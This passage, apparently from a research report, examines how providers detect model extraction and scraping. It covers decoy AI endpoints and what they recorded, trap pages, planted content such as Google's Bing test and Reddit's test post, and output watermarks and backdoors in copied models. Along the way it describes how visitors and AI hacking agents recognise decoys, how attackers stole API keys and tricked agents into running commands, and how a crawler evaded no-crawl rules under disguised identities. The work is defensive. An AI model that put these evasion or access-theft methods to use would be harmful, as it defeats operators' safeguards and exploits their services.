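Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson also cites studies of power station and factory operators, which suggest that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

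The sequential test has the same problem, because its thresholds don't depend on how rare scanners are. Four straight failures give a ratio of 256 with the 20% and 80% rates. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an extractor, the odds that an account is harmless are 999 to 1 before the test and 999 to 256 after it, so the flagged account is still about four times as likely to be harmless as not. A fifth failure would make the odds roughly even, and nine in a row would make extraction more than 250 times as likely. Waiting for a few more failures adds little delay when extractors fail most of the time. With rates of 5% and 20%, however, raising the threshold from 99 to 999 would increase the average wait from about 33 requests to about 49.

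A provider has to keep testing each account, because its owner might start extracting later or someone might steal its key, but repeated testing adds false alarms. If the provider restarted a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day, and the results were independent, it would flag about 26% of harmless customers at least once within 30 days. In practice, the same few customers would probably trigger many of the alarms, because broken scripts fail every day. A provider that investigates an alarm once and records the cause could therefore avoid many of the later ones. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones.

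Scraping is different because robots can make up most of a website's traffic. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI crawlers and other bots caused 80–95% of the traffic to a non-profit site with water-quality data from New York State. When most visitors are robots, even a mediocre detector will usually be right. But a few robots can produce most of the requests. In Tan and Kumar's logs, robots made up about 5% of sessions but up to 85% of page requests. If a detector judges visitors one by one, the large majority of those it judges could still be people.

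Testing on equal numbers of robots and people can also hide the problem. Tan and Kumar trained and tested most of their decision trees this way. When they used ten times as many ordinary sessions as robot sessions, the trees detected far fewer of the robots, and more of the sessions they labelled as robots were false alarms.

### Clients that rarely fail

A provider can measure how often its ordinary customers' requests fail, but it has to guess $\theta_1$ if it has not measured how often extractors' requests fail. If it assumes that extractors fail 20% of the time, it will flag a customer whose faulty software fails that often and miss an extractor whose requests nearly always work.

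An extractor can easily belong to that second group. The provider's documentation lists valid model names and settings, and its official software formats requests correctly. An extractor might also learn from mistakes on one account, or on another company's service with a similar interface, and then send only valid requests from the accounts it uses for harvesting. With assumed failure rates of 20% and 80%, four successes would clear each of those accounts. A scraper can similarly avoid failed requests by taking page addresses from a site map or a search engine.

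The sequential method can also use signals other than failures. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) applied it to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations, since fast-spreading worms contact them unusually quickly even when the connections succeed. An API provider could similarly test how quickly a new account begins heavy use, but a legitimate company moving a finished product to a new provider would look much the same. If an extractor has working access and ordinary traffic levels, the remaining evidence is mostly in the content of its queries.

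## Decoy endpoints and what they have recorded

Tests based on failures must distinguish extractors from a much larger number of customers with broken software. A decoy avoids most of this work because customers have no reason to contact it. Decoys differ mainly in how much they answer. A decoy that answers more gets its visitors to reveal more, but it costs more to run and gives them more chances to notice that it is fake.

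### Addresses that never reply

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses with no working machines behind it. Its operator records whatever arrives and sends nothing back. Web requests normally start with a short exchange in which both sides confirm the connection. A telescope never completes this exchange, so the sender never sends a key, a model name or a prompt. The record contains little more than the time, the sender's address and the port, a number that identifies which program should receive the connection.

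An attempt to reach port 11434 suggests that someone is looking for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, because it uses that port by default. This evidence is weak because some scanners try every port. The sender can also forge the source address, since the telescope has no check that a reply would arrive. Telescopes are cheap if the operator already owns unused addresses. A visitor can't tell a telescope's addresses from other silent ones, but can learn to skip ranges that never respond.

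### Servers with fixed replies

A server that completes the connection can record the whole request, including the prompt. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates 14 AI services without running a model. Nine imitate software that people install on their own servers, such as Ollama. The other five imitate commercial interfaces, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and expect an API key. When a visitor asks for text, the decoy picks one of 40 to 60 prepared replies and changes details such as the token count and request ID.

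InferD runs on one ordinary server. A firewall rule blocks all new outgoing connections, so a visitor can't use the decoy to attack others. A contact shows that someone sent a particular request to an unadvertised server, but it doesn't show bad intent. A substantial share of InferD's visitors belonged to known scanning services.

The sender's address in a log can also be wrong. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that a common way of running decoy software in a container, an isolated package on a server, replaces every visitor's address with the container's gateway address. The software reports no error, so the log looks complete.

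A visitor can recognise a fixed-reply decoy by asking a question with a checkable answer, or by collecting replies until they repeat. Speed is another clue, because a prepared reply can arrive in milliseconds while a real model may need seconds. The decoy's security certificate and header order may also differ from those of the service it imitates.

Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of visitors to test whether the server can reason. *OllamaDrama* gives some reason to doubt this. Its decoy, Ollure, imitates Ollama, and 31,639 of the 52,994 requests to its main text-generation endpoint were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight. Another 1,536 asked for a string of characters in reverse, almost always a new random string, which no list of prepared answers could cover. The senders may only have wanted to know whether a model was working, but the same questions would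 expose a decoy that replied with stock text. (A few busy scripts could have sent most of them, so the share of visitors who test for reasoning might still be small.)

Two of the four Ollure servers therefore solved simple sums, repeated phrases on request and remembered which models each visitor had installed. All four added delays copied from a real Ollama server, including 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor switched to a model that wasn't in memory. The better replies made little difference to how many requests the typical visitor sent, with a median of three per address on the two servers that gave them and two on the simpler ones.

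### Responders that use a language model

A decoy that uses a language model can write a new reply to each request, which makes it much more flexible than one that follows simple rules. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested AI hacking agents on decoys that imitated 16 web applications. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to model-driven decoys and 30.7 to rule-based ones. They could report a suspected decoy and leave, but in most configurations they recognised the model-driven ones well below 40% of the time.

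The model-driven decoys also cost less to run, on average, than the agents attacking them. A decoy's operator loses this advantage if the visitor isn't paying for a model too, because a script can send "hi" thousands of times for almost nothing while the operator pays for every reply.

The applications in *Honeyval* were ordinary web services, and Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that a fake model server is a special case. If a real model generates the server's replies, the operator can't easily reproduce them for analysis, and response times vary in ways a visitor can measure. The visitor also gets a working model to manipulate or use for free.

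Low recognition rates may not last once attackers expect decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI security tester called Rouxii identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19% without them. But an attacker who looks for decoys may mistake real servers for fakes, so Vero and colleagues also test their agents on genuine applications.

Some decoys detect AI agents by hiding instructions in their replies that an agent might follow and a person would ignore. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

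### Decoys inside a real service

An API provider can also put decoys among its genuine endpoints. If someone calls a decoy with a valid key, the provider immediately knows which account the key belongs to. Someone running a decoy elsewhere on the internet usually can't identify the account.

| Decoy | What a contact shows | Cost | How a visitor could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented path | The client tried an address that the documentation doesn't list | A routing rule and a log entry | The path is missing from the documentation and the official client software |
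| Model name that does not exist | The client guessed the name or found it where the provider had planted it | A rule for that name | The name is missing from the price list, or its replies look odd |
| Planted API key | Someone found the key and tried it | Little to create, more work to place and track | The key was suspiciously easy to find, or gives no useful access |

A request to an undocumented path is the weakest evidence of the three, because general-purpose scanners try long lists of paths on any server. Three of InferD's visitors tried 14 variants of the paths on one imitated service, some with doubled slashes. A provider could reduce this noise by using a long random path and mentioning it in only one place, such as an old configuration file. A request to that path would then show that someone had read the file, though the reader might be a curious customer or a security researcher.

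Decoy model names are harder to choose. If the name appears in the official list of models, the decoy will catch customers whose software tries everything on the list. If the provider leaves the name off, only people who guess names will find it, and an ordinary developer or coding assistant can guess a plausible name by mistake. An implausible name would avoid these false alarms, but nobody would guess it, so the provider would have to plant it somewhere too.

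Visitors also invent model names. Ollure recorded requests for a model called "zz_nonexistent_model_probe_qq". *OllamaDrama* interprets such requests as tests of access, but they would also expose a decoy that claims to offer every model. They could expose a decoy inside a real service too, if its fake model is the only unlisted name that works.

A planted key is better evidence, because nobody can guess a long random string. If the provider plants a different key in each location, it also learns where the visitor found the key. Use of a key doesn't show why the visitor wanted the model, and some security tools test leaked keys to see whether they work. InferD recorded no use of its planted keys in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this mainly to not having put the keys where thieves collect them.

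No one appears to have published a test of any of these decoys inside a commercial model API, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A provider would have to measure it on its own customers before relying on the decoys to close accounts.

### Deployments since October 2025

Most of the published records come from companies that sell security products. GreyNoise monitors internet scanning, and Zenity Labs belongs to a company that secures AI agents. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) analyses visits to decoys run by Pillar Security. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers several kinds of AI software, and Sekoia ran a fake installation of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. The two university studies, from Luxembourg and Denmark, are by researchers with no product to sell.

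| Source | Decoys | Period | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama servers | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | Exposed AI servers | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity Labs | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe and OpenClaw | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 checks for a working server and 31,000 reads of model lists |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 14 imitated services | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses |
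| *OllamaDrama* | Four imitations of Ollama | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses |
| Wiz | LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Ollama and others | 90 days, published in August 2026 | No total |
| Sekoia | One Flowise server | Published in October 2026 | One attacker described |

*OllamaDrama* also cites HIVE-AI, a decoy for five AI services. HIVE-AI recorded 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, and its main purpose was to test a system for analysing attacks. Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI, Part 1* introduces another project, whose measurements had not been published when Hammouchi and Lenzini reviewed it.

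These counts are a poor measure of attack activity. One session can contain many requests, and a few visitors can account for most of a total. In GreyNoise's data, 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total, came from two addresses over eleven days. One of those addresses is in the range that Cohen and Fogel advise readers to block, so the two companies may have counted some of the same visitors. Security companies also have an incentive to classify visits as attacks, and GreyNoise's "attack sessions" include visits that only sent the word "hi".

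Starting on 28 December 2025, the two addresses in GreyNoise's data sent requests to at least 73 model endpoints, using the formats of OpenAI and Google. The prompts were short and harmless, such as a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thought the senders were looking for badly configured proxy servers that would give them access to commercial models. It believed they were professional attackers, partly because both addresses had a long history of attacks on other software. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* reports that another company, Defused, had seen someone query decoys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude shortly before GreyNoise published its findings.

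GreyNoise thought the other campaign in its data, by contrast, was probably run by security researchers or people looking for flaws to report for a reward. They tried to make the decoys contact an outside server, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. The attacks came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them shared a technical fingerprint, which suggested a common tool.

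Cohen and Fogel describe a trade in stolen access. Bots search for open servers, and a second set of machines tests them, on average two to eight hours later. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers for 40–60% less than the normal price. This operation accounts for only part of the 35,000 sessions, which Cohen and Fogel attribute to several actors. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign aimed at servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools.

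The decoys in Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* are spread across several cloud providers and regions, which helps distinguish internet-wide scanning from targeted visits. Two visitors sent about 44,000 requests. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. The other sent "hello" to 31 models on an imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to commercial providers, and tried 40 different keys. A real API would have logged a run of 401 errors as one address tried many wrong keys. Zenity Labs suspects a malicious campaign because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses, but it concedes that researchers use the same techniques.

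Some visitors wanted the keys stored on the server more than its models. According to Wiz, attackers read the master key of a LiteLLM gateway from the computer's memory and asked the gateway to name its model. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up its allowance or move on. Three addresses sent InferD 601 requests carrying a program for stealing credentials. The program searched for about 80 named settings, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. On Sekoia's server, one attacker stole credentials and tried to make the AI agent help with further attacks.

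These thefts fit the hypothesis that decoys and error logs mostly catch people looking for access. They don't show that the thieves planned to copy a model, and none of the sources claims this.

### Did any visitor try to extract a model?

To copy a model's abilities, an extractor needs a large number of different prompts. Many will share a structure, for example a fixed instruction to explain every step followed by a new problem each time. The extractor will also want long answers and has to keep them. A decoy can't see whether a visitor keeps the answers, but it can record some signs of it:

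- The client reads each answer to the end.
- It retries only the prompts whose answers were incomplete.
- It works through a list of prompts in order and rarely repeats one that succeeded.

The decoy's operator could also put a unique marker in a reply and watch for it to reappear, which would show that someone had kept and reused the text. InferD can do this only in replies to visitors who use a planted key. Nobody used one, so the absence of returning markers doesn't show whether anyone reused InferD's replies.

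*OllamaDrama* has the most detailed breakdown of prompts. Apart from arithmetic, greetings and other simple tests, visitors sent 2,008 requests for general knowledge or creative writing and 51 for computer code. These 2,059 requests contained at most 63 different prompts, including a question about the capital of France, so a student model would learn almost nothing from the answers.

The longest prompts came from visitors who wanted free computing for their own agents. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a visitor who sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt on 20 March 2026. The prompt contained the instructions for Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, and directed it at a French auction site. Another visitor sent definitions for 150 hacking tools, and a third connected a coding agent. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* compares this behaviour to cryptomining, in which intruders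 use other people's computers to earn digital currency.

Agent prompts are long because the server keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software has to resend the instructions, tool definitions and conversation every time. A rule based only on long, structured prompts would therefore flag agents as extractors. Task variety helps to separate them, because an agent usually repeats the same opening and continues one job, while an extractor moves from problem to problem. Checking for variety could still fail if the extractor wanted to copy a model's skill at using tools, since it would then need conversations much like an ordinary agent's.

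None of the deployments reported a series of prompts that looked like extraction. This is only weak evidence that extractors don't visit open servers, because most of the decoys were unlikely to hold their interest. A fixed reply has no value as training data, so an extractor who checked the answers would leave after a few requests.

Many of the decoys also imitated Ollama, which people mostly use to run open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so there is little reason to reconstruct them from their answers. Visitors to InferD's Ollama decoy mostly asked for Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models, many of them small enough to run on a home computer, though Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that the type of decoy partly determined these requests. An imitation of LiteLLM is probably better bait for model extraction, because a real LiteLLM gateway can give access to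 closed commercial models.

Some decoys don't record the prompts needed to detect model extraction. In several attacks Wiz describes, someone tricked an AI agent into running commands. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely prompt from published techniques. Records like these could show that someone had broken into a server, but not that they had sent it 10,000 physics problems.

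The trade in access is the most plausible link between this traffic and extraction. Some of the resellers that Anthropic says supply AI labs in China might get their access from exposed servers or stolen keys. Ollure also received 172 system prompts that told its model to pretend to be kimi-k2.7-code or glm-5.2, both much more capable models. A reseller might send such prompts to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, although *OllamaDrama* doesn't establish who sent them. No study has traced access from a decoy's visitor to a buyer who copied a model, so decoys may at best catch some of the extractors' suppliers.

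### Why the genuine API's customers don't appear

A customer's software gets the API's address from the documentation or the official client library and connects to it directly. A decoy at another address therefore records none of this traffic, however many extraction prompts the customer sends to the real model.

An outside decoy can help the provider only if the same operation also searches for open servers, contacts the decoy, and leaves a trace that the provider can match with an account. Suppose that 20% of extractors search for open servers, half of those reach a decoy, and the provider can match 10% of those visitors with an account. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the chances shrink:

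$$0.20\times0.50\times0.10=0.01$$

The provider would identify one extractor in a hundred. A single decoy might reach fewer than half of the searchers. The busiest of the four Ollure servers recorded 1,423 of the 2,793 addresses that contacted any of them, and some searchers presumably missed all four. More decoys would improve that figure, but not the other two. Matching is difficult when an extractor searches from rented servers and buys API access through a proxy.

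A decoy that imitated a commercial API more closely still wouldn't attract that API's customers. Some extractors buy access from resellers, so a decoy that posed as a reseller could reach them. But its customers would soon notice poor answers, so the operator would probably have to supply real output from a strong model, which is what the provider wanted to protect.

A decoy inside the real service can at least receive requests from the provider's own customers. It would catch an extractor who explores undocumented paths, guesses model names or tries a stolen key that the provider planted. An extractor who queries a listed model through a paid account and the official client library doesn't need to do any of these things.

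## Decoy pages and planted content against web scraping

Decoys are more likely to work against scrapers than against a model's customers, because most scrapers find content by following links, and site owners control where their links lead. Owners can set up a trap page that has no visible link to it, or that they ask crawlers not to open, so a visit suggests a crawler. They can also use planted content, which is unique text or data that a collector can reach by only one route. If that content later appears elsewhere, someone probably copied it by that route. Mapmakers use the same method when they draw a street that doesn't exist.

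### Trap pages and robots.txt

Many trap pages rely on robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid. To keep all crawlers out of one folder, a site might write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /old-drafts/
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler, though a site can also name a particular one. The file is only a request, and the server will still deliver the forbidden pages to anyone who asks for them.

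Ignoring a site's robots.txt file may not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that website owners most often hope to use. Among other things, the DMCA forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of doing this, and a New York court dismissed the claim in its *Opinion and Order* (2025). According to Sookman (2025), this was the first ruling in AI copyright litigation that crawling a site against its robots.txt file does not violate that part of the law.

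To catch crawlers that ignore robots.txt, a site that lists an empty folder in the file also needs a link to that folder, hidden from human visitors. A crawler that ignores the file will probably follow the link, while one that obeys the file won't. Without the link, a crawler that ignores robots.txt would never learn that the folder exists, and most visitors would probably be people or attack tools that had read the file in search of something worth hiding.

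The server's log shows whether a crawler fetched robots.txt before opening the forbidden page. If it did, it had the instructions and didn't follow them. If it didn't, its operator may just be careless, or the crawler may be using a copy from an earlier visit.

Cloudflare has offered a ready-made trap, AI Labyrinth, since March 2025. Once a website's owner turns the feature on, Cloudflare serves linked, AI-generated pages when it detects inappropriate bot activity (Cloudflare, *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth*, 2025). The links are invisible and have a "nofollow" tag, a standard request that crawlers not follow them (Cloudflare documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, last updated August 2026).

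Cloudflare traps unwanted crawlers in a maze of machine-written pages to waste their time. It chose this over blocking them because a block can alert attackers, who then change their approach, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*. The maze can also help detect crawlers if human visitors don't follow its links that far, as the headline of PC Gamer's *No real human would go four links deep into a maze* claims. This is plausible, but a site would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own visitors.

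If Cloudflare serves the maze only to visitors that already look suspicious, following its links deeper mostly confirms that suspicion, and a crawler that passes for a person would never see the maze.

### Harmless visits to a trap page

Some browsers load linked pages before the user clicks. If a browser preloads the hidden link, the log will show a visit from a real person's browser to a page that the person never saw. Counting only visitors who go several links deep should remove most of these false alarms, because a browser normally preloads only the pages linked from the open page.

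Screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, work from a page's code, so they will announce a decoy link even if it is white text on a white background. Sighted visitors won't notice the link, but a blind visitor may open it. Web developers can mark the link so that screen readers skip it, but a scraper can look for the same mark, which makes the decoy easier to avoid.

Web archives try to save whole sites, and an archive crawler that follows every link will go as deep into the decoy pages as a scraper would, so depth can't distinguish the two. The site can exempt the archives it knows, but it should check their network addresses, because any scraper can copy the name that an archive's crawler uses.

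AI agents that browse for a person are probably the hardest to classify. An agent may read the page's code, follow the hidden link and carry on with its task without its user noticing. The visit is automated, but the agent may only be looking up one train timetable. Request timing won't necessarily be enough to classify the visit, since Kang and colleagues' classifier did poorly when given only three requests.

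A single visit to a trap is therefore a better reason to check the visitor's other requests than to block the visitor. Those requests would point to scraping if they covered several thousand pages in an hour, but not if they covered two pages and included a completed booking.

### Google's invented searches

Planted content avoids most of these false alarms, because nobody types a long random string by accident. But it relies on the claim that only one route leads to the content, which may be wrong, and people can also disagree about how to characterize the copying. Both problems came up when Google tested whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results.

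Google's engineers had long suspected that Bing was copying their results, and in late October 2010 they noticed that Bing's top result matched Google's much more often. InternetNews' *Google-Microsoft Search Cheat Charges Heat Up* gives the example of "torsorophy", a misspelled name for an eyelid operation. Google corrected the spelling and put a Wikipedia article first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but returned the same article.

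Google engineers suspected that Microsoft's browser and toolbars were reporting what people clicked, so in December they made up about 100 searches that nobody would normally type. One was "hiybbprqag", which gave The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag* its title. For each search, the engineers manually placed an unrelated page at the top of Google's results. Twenty engineers then took home laptops with Internet Explorer, typed the searches into Google and clicked on the planted results.

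Planted results began to appear on Bing within a couple of weeks. According to eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results*, only seven to nine of the roughly 100 appeared, and Google didn't know why the others hadn't.

The pages had nothing to do with the search words, so Bing is very unlikely to have matched them independently. The test is strong evidence that information from Google's results pages reached Bing. Google inferred that Bing was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. In a statement reproduced in Discover's *Google's 'Bing Sting' Suggests Microsoft's Search Engine Plays Dirty*, Microsoft vice president Harry Shum said that users who opted in shared data about their clicks, and that Bing used this data as one of many signals.

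Both descriptions are consistent with the test results. A search engine has almost no other data about an invented word, so a few clicks could determine what it shows, while the same clicks might barely affect an ordinary search. The test therefore couldn't measure how much Google influenced Bing's normal rankings. To check how the planted results reached Bing, Google's engineers could also have clicked on a second set in a browser that sent nothing to Microsoft.

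The low success rate matters to anyone who wants to use this method. If each planted item has an 8% chance of reappearing, a single item will miss real copying 92% of the time. For a 95% chance that at least one of $n$ items reappears, the planter needs

$$1-0.92^{\,n}\ge 0.95$$

which means at least 36 items. This assumes that the items succeed or fail independently. If the copier filters out all nonsense words, planting more of them won't help.

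### Cloudflare's unlisted domains

Perplexity is an AI company whose "answer engine" answers questions from web pages and cites its sources. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still access their content even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

Corral, Singhal and two colleagues at Cloudflare described a test of this complaint in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025). They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, and published no links to them. Each domain had a robots.txt file that forbade all crawling, and firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

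The visiting software identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and changed them when blocked. Sometimes it didn't fetch robots.txt at all, and it couldn't have been relying on a copy from an earlier visit because the domain was brand-new.

The answers show that Perplexity's service obtained pages that the site had closed to it. They don't show that Perplexity can discover unlisted sites, since the testers asked about the domains and presumably gave it the addresses. They also don't prove that Perplexity ran the disguised browser itself, because a contractor could have fetched the pages for it.

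Corral and colleagues also estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. A few test domains can't establish these totals, which depend on a fingerprint that Cloudflare built from network signals and machine learning. Any error in the fingerprint would attribute other people's traffic to Perplexity. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots and recommends its products in the article.

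The purpose of the visits is also open to dispute. Perplexity fetched these pages after someone asked about them, which is different from collecting pages in bulk to train a model. Perplexity claims on its help pages that it crawls only in compliance with robots.txt. Whether the visits contradict that claim depends largely on whether fetching a page to answer one user's question counts as crawling. Cloudflare evidently thinks it does.

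The comparison with ChatGPT is the most convincing part of the test. OpenAI's crawler, ChatGPT-User, fetched robots.txt and stopped. When the testers removed the prohibition from robots.txt but showed the crawler a block page, it stopped again, and no other crawler came in its place. OpenAI's browsing agent also signs its requests, so a website can distinguish it from a disguised scraper.

Two companies are too few to estimate how often crawlers in general obey robots.txt. By then, more than 2.5 million websites had used Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training, but that figure doesn't measure how many crawlers comply. To measure compliance, a site could forbid a folder for some weeks, allow it for some weeks, and compare each crawler's visits. The site would learn much less about crawlers that pose as Chrome than about those that give their real names.

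### Reddit's test post

The discussion site Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. On 22 October 2025, it sued Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping services or tools: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three scraped Reddit's text from Google's results pages because Reddit's own site was harder to scrape, and that Perplexity was a customer of at least one of them.

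To test this, Reddit created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that appeared nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine produced the post's contents. Reddit compares the post to a marked banknote.

If access was as restricted as Reddit claims, the text must have passed through Google. Perplexity probably looked it up when someone asked, because training a model on it would usually take much longer than a few hours. The test can't show who took the text from Google. Reddit concluded that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" must have done it, but a company outside the lawsuit could also have supplied it.

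Perplexity (2026) attacked this gap in its March motion to dismiss. It called the conclusion speculation in the alternative, and argued that the test showed, at most, that it was at the end of a long chain, after someone else had got past Google's defences. It also described its answer as containing text "similar" to the post. Reddit's description of the test doesn't quote the post. Including a long random string in the post would have ruled out any dispute about similarity.

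Reddit had other evidence about the scrapers. It obtained figures from Google by subpoena for the first 13 days of July 2025:

| Company | Results pages with Reddit data, 1–6 July | 7–13 July |
|---|---|---|
| SerpApi | 784 million | 1,058 million |
| Oxylabs | 333 million | 448 million |
| AWMProxy | 218 million | 264 million |

The total is about 3.1 billion pages, of which SerpApi accounts for 59%. These counts come from Google's traffic records, not from a decoy. They are evidence of who scraped Google on a large scale, but they don't connect any of the three with the test post.

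Google's logs might provide that connection. A new post with unusual wording would appear in the results of very few searches, so Google could check which automated clients had received a page containing it. Reddit could also repeat the test with several posts, each open to a different search engine, and one open to none. If only the post open to Google reappeared, a general leak from Reddit would be much less likely.

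Traffic records without planted content have a different limitation, because they may not show who sent the requests. In January 2026, Reddit noticed some home internet addresses requesting far more data than people normally do. It suspected one of the defendants but did not say which, and Perplexity replied that nothing tied the traffic to any of them.

SerpApi (2026) mainly disputed the law. It argued that it had never been accused of visiting Reddit's site directly, that Google's results pages are public, and that the posts belong to Reddit's users.

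The judge mostly sided with Reddit on 31 July 2026, according to Weld's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* (2026). The main DMCA claims and a civil conspiracy claim survived. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Google's bot-blocking system counts as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. A robots.txt file had not met that test in the OpenAI case.

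The judge also found it plausible that SerpApi had bypassed the system with proxies and false browser identities, and that Perplexity had run the queries itself. But a court at this stage assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they amount to a case. Loeb & Loeb don't mention the test post among the judge's reasons, so it is unclear how much the post contributed.

The case is going ahead without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence and that SerpApi has brought an antitrust counterclaim. Reddit must still prove who did the scraping, and SerpApi's and Perplexity's own business records could be better evidence of that than another test post.

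### From web pages to a model's API

Trap pages are of little use on a model's API because they distinguish programs from people, and every API client is a program. An API also has no links for a crawler to follow. The nearest substitutes are decoys inside the real service, but an extractor with a working account has no need to use them.

Planted content applies better to model extraction than decoy pages do, and Google's test is the closest parallel. Bing apparently learned which result went with which search, much as a student model learns which answer goes with which prompt. A provider could place unusual text in its answers and check whether a competitor's model reproduces it.

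A model provider that plants text in its answers would probably have to wait longer than Reddit did, and the text might never reappear. Perplexity could look up the test post and repeat it, but a student model learns from a large number of answers and may not reproduce any of them word for word. The extractor may also rephrase or filter the answers before training. So a planted phrase that fails to reappear would be even weaker evidence of innocence than the 90 or so results that never showed up on Bing.

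Google could plant false results without misleading its users, because no user would type those searches, and its engineers could then send the searches through the browser they suspected. A model provider lacks this advantage because an extractor chooses its own prompts, so a false answer to a prompt that nobody sends will never enter its training data. The provider would have to alter its answers to prompts that extractors use, which honest customers may also send.

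## Decoy answers from the model itself

Extractors with paid accounts may never query a decoy endpoint, but they do collect the real model's answers. A provider can therefore use the model itself as the decoy by altering or extending its replies. These decoy answers can be designed to expose the person asking, waste their queries, or mark any copy they train. The first two can take effect during the extraction, but a mark is useful only once the copy exists and the provider can query it.

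### Wrong labels as a signature

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that sits in front of an image classifier and gives wrong labels to a small, secret share of the images that customers send. A copy trained on these answers also learns the wrong labels. The classifier's owner can later send those images to a suspected copy and count how many of the wrong labels it repeats.

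DAWN chooses which images to mislabel with a keyed hash, a calculation that turns each image into a random-looking number that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. If the first half of the number falls below a set limit, the image gets a wrong label, and the second half determines which one. The same image gets the same label from every account, so an extractor can't find the wrong labels by submitting an image twice. Changing a few pixels might still reveal them, so DAWN can instead hash the classifier's simplified representation of the image. In a test on handwritten digits, at least about 85% of the mislabeled images kept their wrong labels after small changes.

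An owner needs very few wrong labels to recognize a copy of their model. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Szyller and colleagues calculated that wrong labels for 109 of 25,600 queries, or 0.43%, would be enough. The owner would treat a model as a copy if it repeated more than half of them. Even if the owner checked a model against a million customers' sets of wrong labels, the calculated chance of accusing an unrelated model would be below 1 in $2^{64}$. In six test extractions, the copies repeated between 71% and 100% of the wrong labels.

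DAWN is also meant to show which customer made the copy, but it does this less convincingly. The label depends only on the image, so two customers who send the same public images receive the same wrong labels, and a copy made by either would match both. Splitting the work between accounts causes another problem, because each account needs its own set of wrong labels. The classifiers in the tests needed 27 to 109 per account. In the campaigns Anthropic reported, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, and 27 to 109 wrong answers in 700 would be about 4% to 16%.

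An extractor with plenty of images of their own can remove the mark by training the copy further, or by making a copy of the copy. DAWN also can't identify a copy that is kept private, because the original model's owner can't send it the test images.

### A hidden weakness in the copy

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a preset answer whenever a certain signal appears. Here the signal is a small patch of pixels. If the owner adds it to any picture, the copy should assign the picture to a class the owner chose in advance.

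The extractor trains the copy on their own clean images and never sees the patch, so the weakness has to pass through the classifier's answers. These answers are lists of probabilities, one for each class. The owner replaces the classifier's last layer, which produces the probabilities, and then repeats three steps 30 times:

1. Train a small stand-in model on the new layer's answers, as an extractor would.
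2. Adjust the patch until it pushes the stand-in towards the chosen class.
3. Adjust the layer so that it responds to the patch in the same way but still classifies ordinary images correctly.

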